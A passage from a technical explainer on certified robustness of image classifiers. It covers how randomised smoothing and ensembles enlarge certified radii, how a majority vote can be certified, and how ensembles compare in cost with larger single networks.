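A small change to the image shifts the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly, so most copies drawn after the change were already likely before it. The share of copies given the winning label can therefore fall only gradually, however irregular the network is. So the proof does not need the network's weights or gradients, and gradient masking cannot inflate the guarantee.

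The defence has to estimate p from a sample, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. With 1,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, even a unanimous vote proves only that p is at least 99.3%, which limits the radius to 2.46σ.

### How averaging enlarges the certified radius

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) smooths an ensemble instead of a single network. For each noisy copy of an image, the ensemble averages its members' logits and picks the class with the highest average. The members share an architecture and differ only in their training seeds.

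The noise makes each member's margin, the lead of the correct label over its closest rival, vary from copy to copy. Averaging cancels part of this variation. If the margins of k members have equal variance and correlation ζ, then

$$\frac{\text{variance for the ensemble}}{\text{variance for one member}} = \frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k} .$$

Suppose the margins are normally distributed around the same positive mean, m, with standard deviation s. A single member then gets a share p = Φ(m/s) of the copies right, and its certified radius is σm/s. Averaging leaves m unchanged and shrinks s, so it multiplies the radius by

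$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+\zeta(k-1)}} .$$

This is the same factor as for the linear ensemble, with r, the cosine between the members' gradients, in place of ζ. For linear classifiers, r and ζ are equal because the angle between the gradients determines how similarly the margins respond to noise.

| Correlation ζ | 3 members | 10 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
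| 0.7 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.41 |

Horváth and colleagues measured gains in this range. Ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than that of their strongest member, counting pictures without a correct certificate as 0. The best ensembles averaged 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet. In the simple formula, a 5% gain from ten members corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.9, and a 21% gain to roughly 0.65. These networks were still very similar, and more diverse ones might gain more.

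Diversity alone is not enough, because the radius in the formula is proportional to m. If the average margin favours a wrong label, reducing the variance only makes the wrong answer more stable. According to Bai and colleagues' summary of related theory, which includes a 2022 analysis of certified ensembles by Zhuolin Yang and colleagues, larger margins, more diverse gradients and more diverse second choices all contribute to an ensemble's robustness.

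The best way to combine the members can depend on the radius. *CEAR* (2026) found that a geometric median, which limits the influence of outlying members, worked well at small radii, where members were confident, but that giving stronger members more weight worked better at larger radii. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019), which uses a different kind of certificate, also notes that equal weights do not guarantee an improvement when there are few models to choose from.

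Euclidean radii are hard to compare with the budgets used elsewhere. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, twice the ensemble's average radius. A colour ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has far more values. If all of them may change, a radius of 1.11 guarantees protection only up to about 0.003 per value, which is less than the step between two of the 256 levels in a digital picture. The certificates are much stronger against changes concentrated in a few pixels.

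### Certifying a majority vote

A vote among separately certified members can itself be certified without assuming anything about noise or correlation. Suppose that three members all label a picture correctly, with certified radii of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A change of length 0.3 may fool the third member but cannot fool the first two, and they form a majority that keeps the vote correct. The same holds for every change shorter than 0.4, so the vote is certified to 0.4.

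With three members, the vote's certified radius is the second largest of the members' certified radii. With N members, where N is odd, it is the (N + 1)/2-th largest, counting the radius of a member that misclassifies the image as 0. If the certificates come from randomised smoothing, the chance that at least one of three certificates is wrong is at most three times the chance that a single one is.

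On this picture, the vote's certificate is weaker than the first member's. Voting can still help across many pictures, because the strongest member may change from one picture to the next. Here is an invented example:

| | Member A | Member B | Member C | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Picture 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Picture 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
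| Certified accuracy at 0.3 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Certified accuracy at 0.45 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |

The vote is better at the smaller radius and worse at the larger one. The guarantee doesn't require diverse members, but the vote can improve on a single member only if the three members' radii differ on some pictures.

The certificate may also understate how robust the vote is. For example, if three linear classifiers have perpendicular gradients and equal margins m, an attacker has to fool two of them, which takes a change of length 1.41m. The rule certifies only m because it does not account for the angles between the gradients.

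### Several models or one larger one

MixedNUTS needs about 25% more computation per image than its robust member on CIFAR-10, 39% more on CIFAR-100 and twice as much on ImageNet. It also nearly doubles the number of parameters. For a defender who already has a robust model and cares about clean accuracy, the gains may well justify this overhead, since MixedNUTS needs no retraining.

Certificates require more computation. Randomised smoothing may require classifying many thousands of noisy copies of each picture, and an ensemble of ten multiplies that work by ten. Horváth and colleagues reduce it by sampling in stages and stopping early on easy pictures, which made certification up to 55 times faster when they fixed the radius in advance. They also run the full ensemble only on copies where the first few members disagree. A single network could use the staged sampling too, so much of the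 speed-up does not depend on having an ensemble. The larger radius does depend on the ensemble, because averaging its members raises p, while testing more copies with a single network only improves the estimate of p.

A larger single model is a strong alternative to an ensemble for raising robust accuracy. RobustBench lists three networks of different sizes from one 2021 study, all trained with 100 million synthetic images. Robust accuracy was 58.50% for the smallest (a ResNet-18 variant), 63.38% for WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for WideResNet-70-16. On the same list, the ensemble of three ResNet-50s is only 2.3 points above a single ResNet-50, and the two also differ in their training.

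Making a single network larger does not always improve it. Bai and colleagues trained one to match the size and computation of a MixedNUTS pair, and it was no better than the smaller original. They suggest that the training schedule no longer suited the larger network, which is plausible given the leaderboard results. A fair comparison would tune the single network and the pair separately and give them the same total computation.

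Combining robust models may also help less than combining undefended ones, because attacks transfer better between adversarially trained models. The most reliable gains from combining robust models have been about five percentage points of robust accuracy for small networks, and a certified radius up to a fifth larger.
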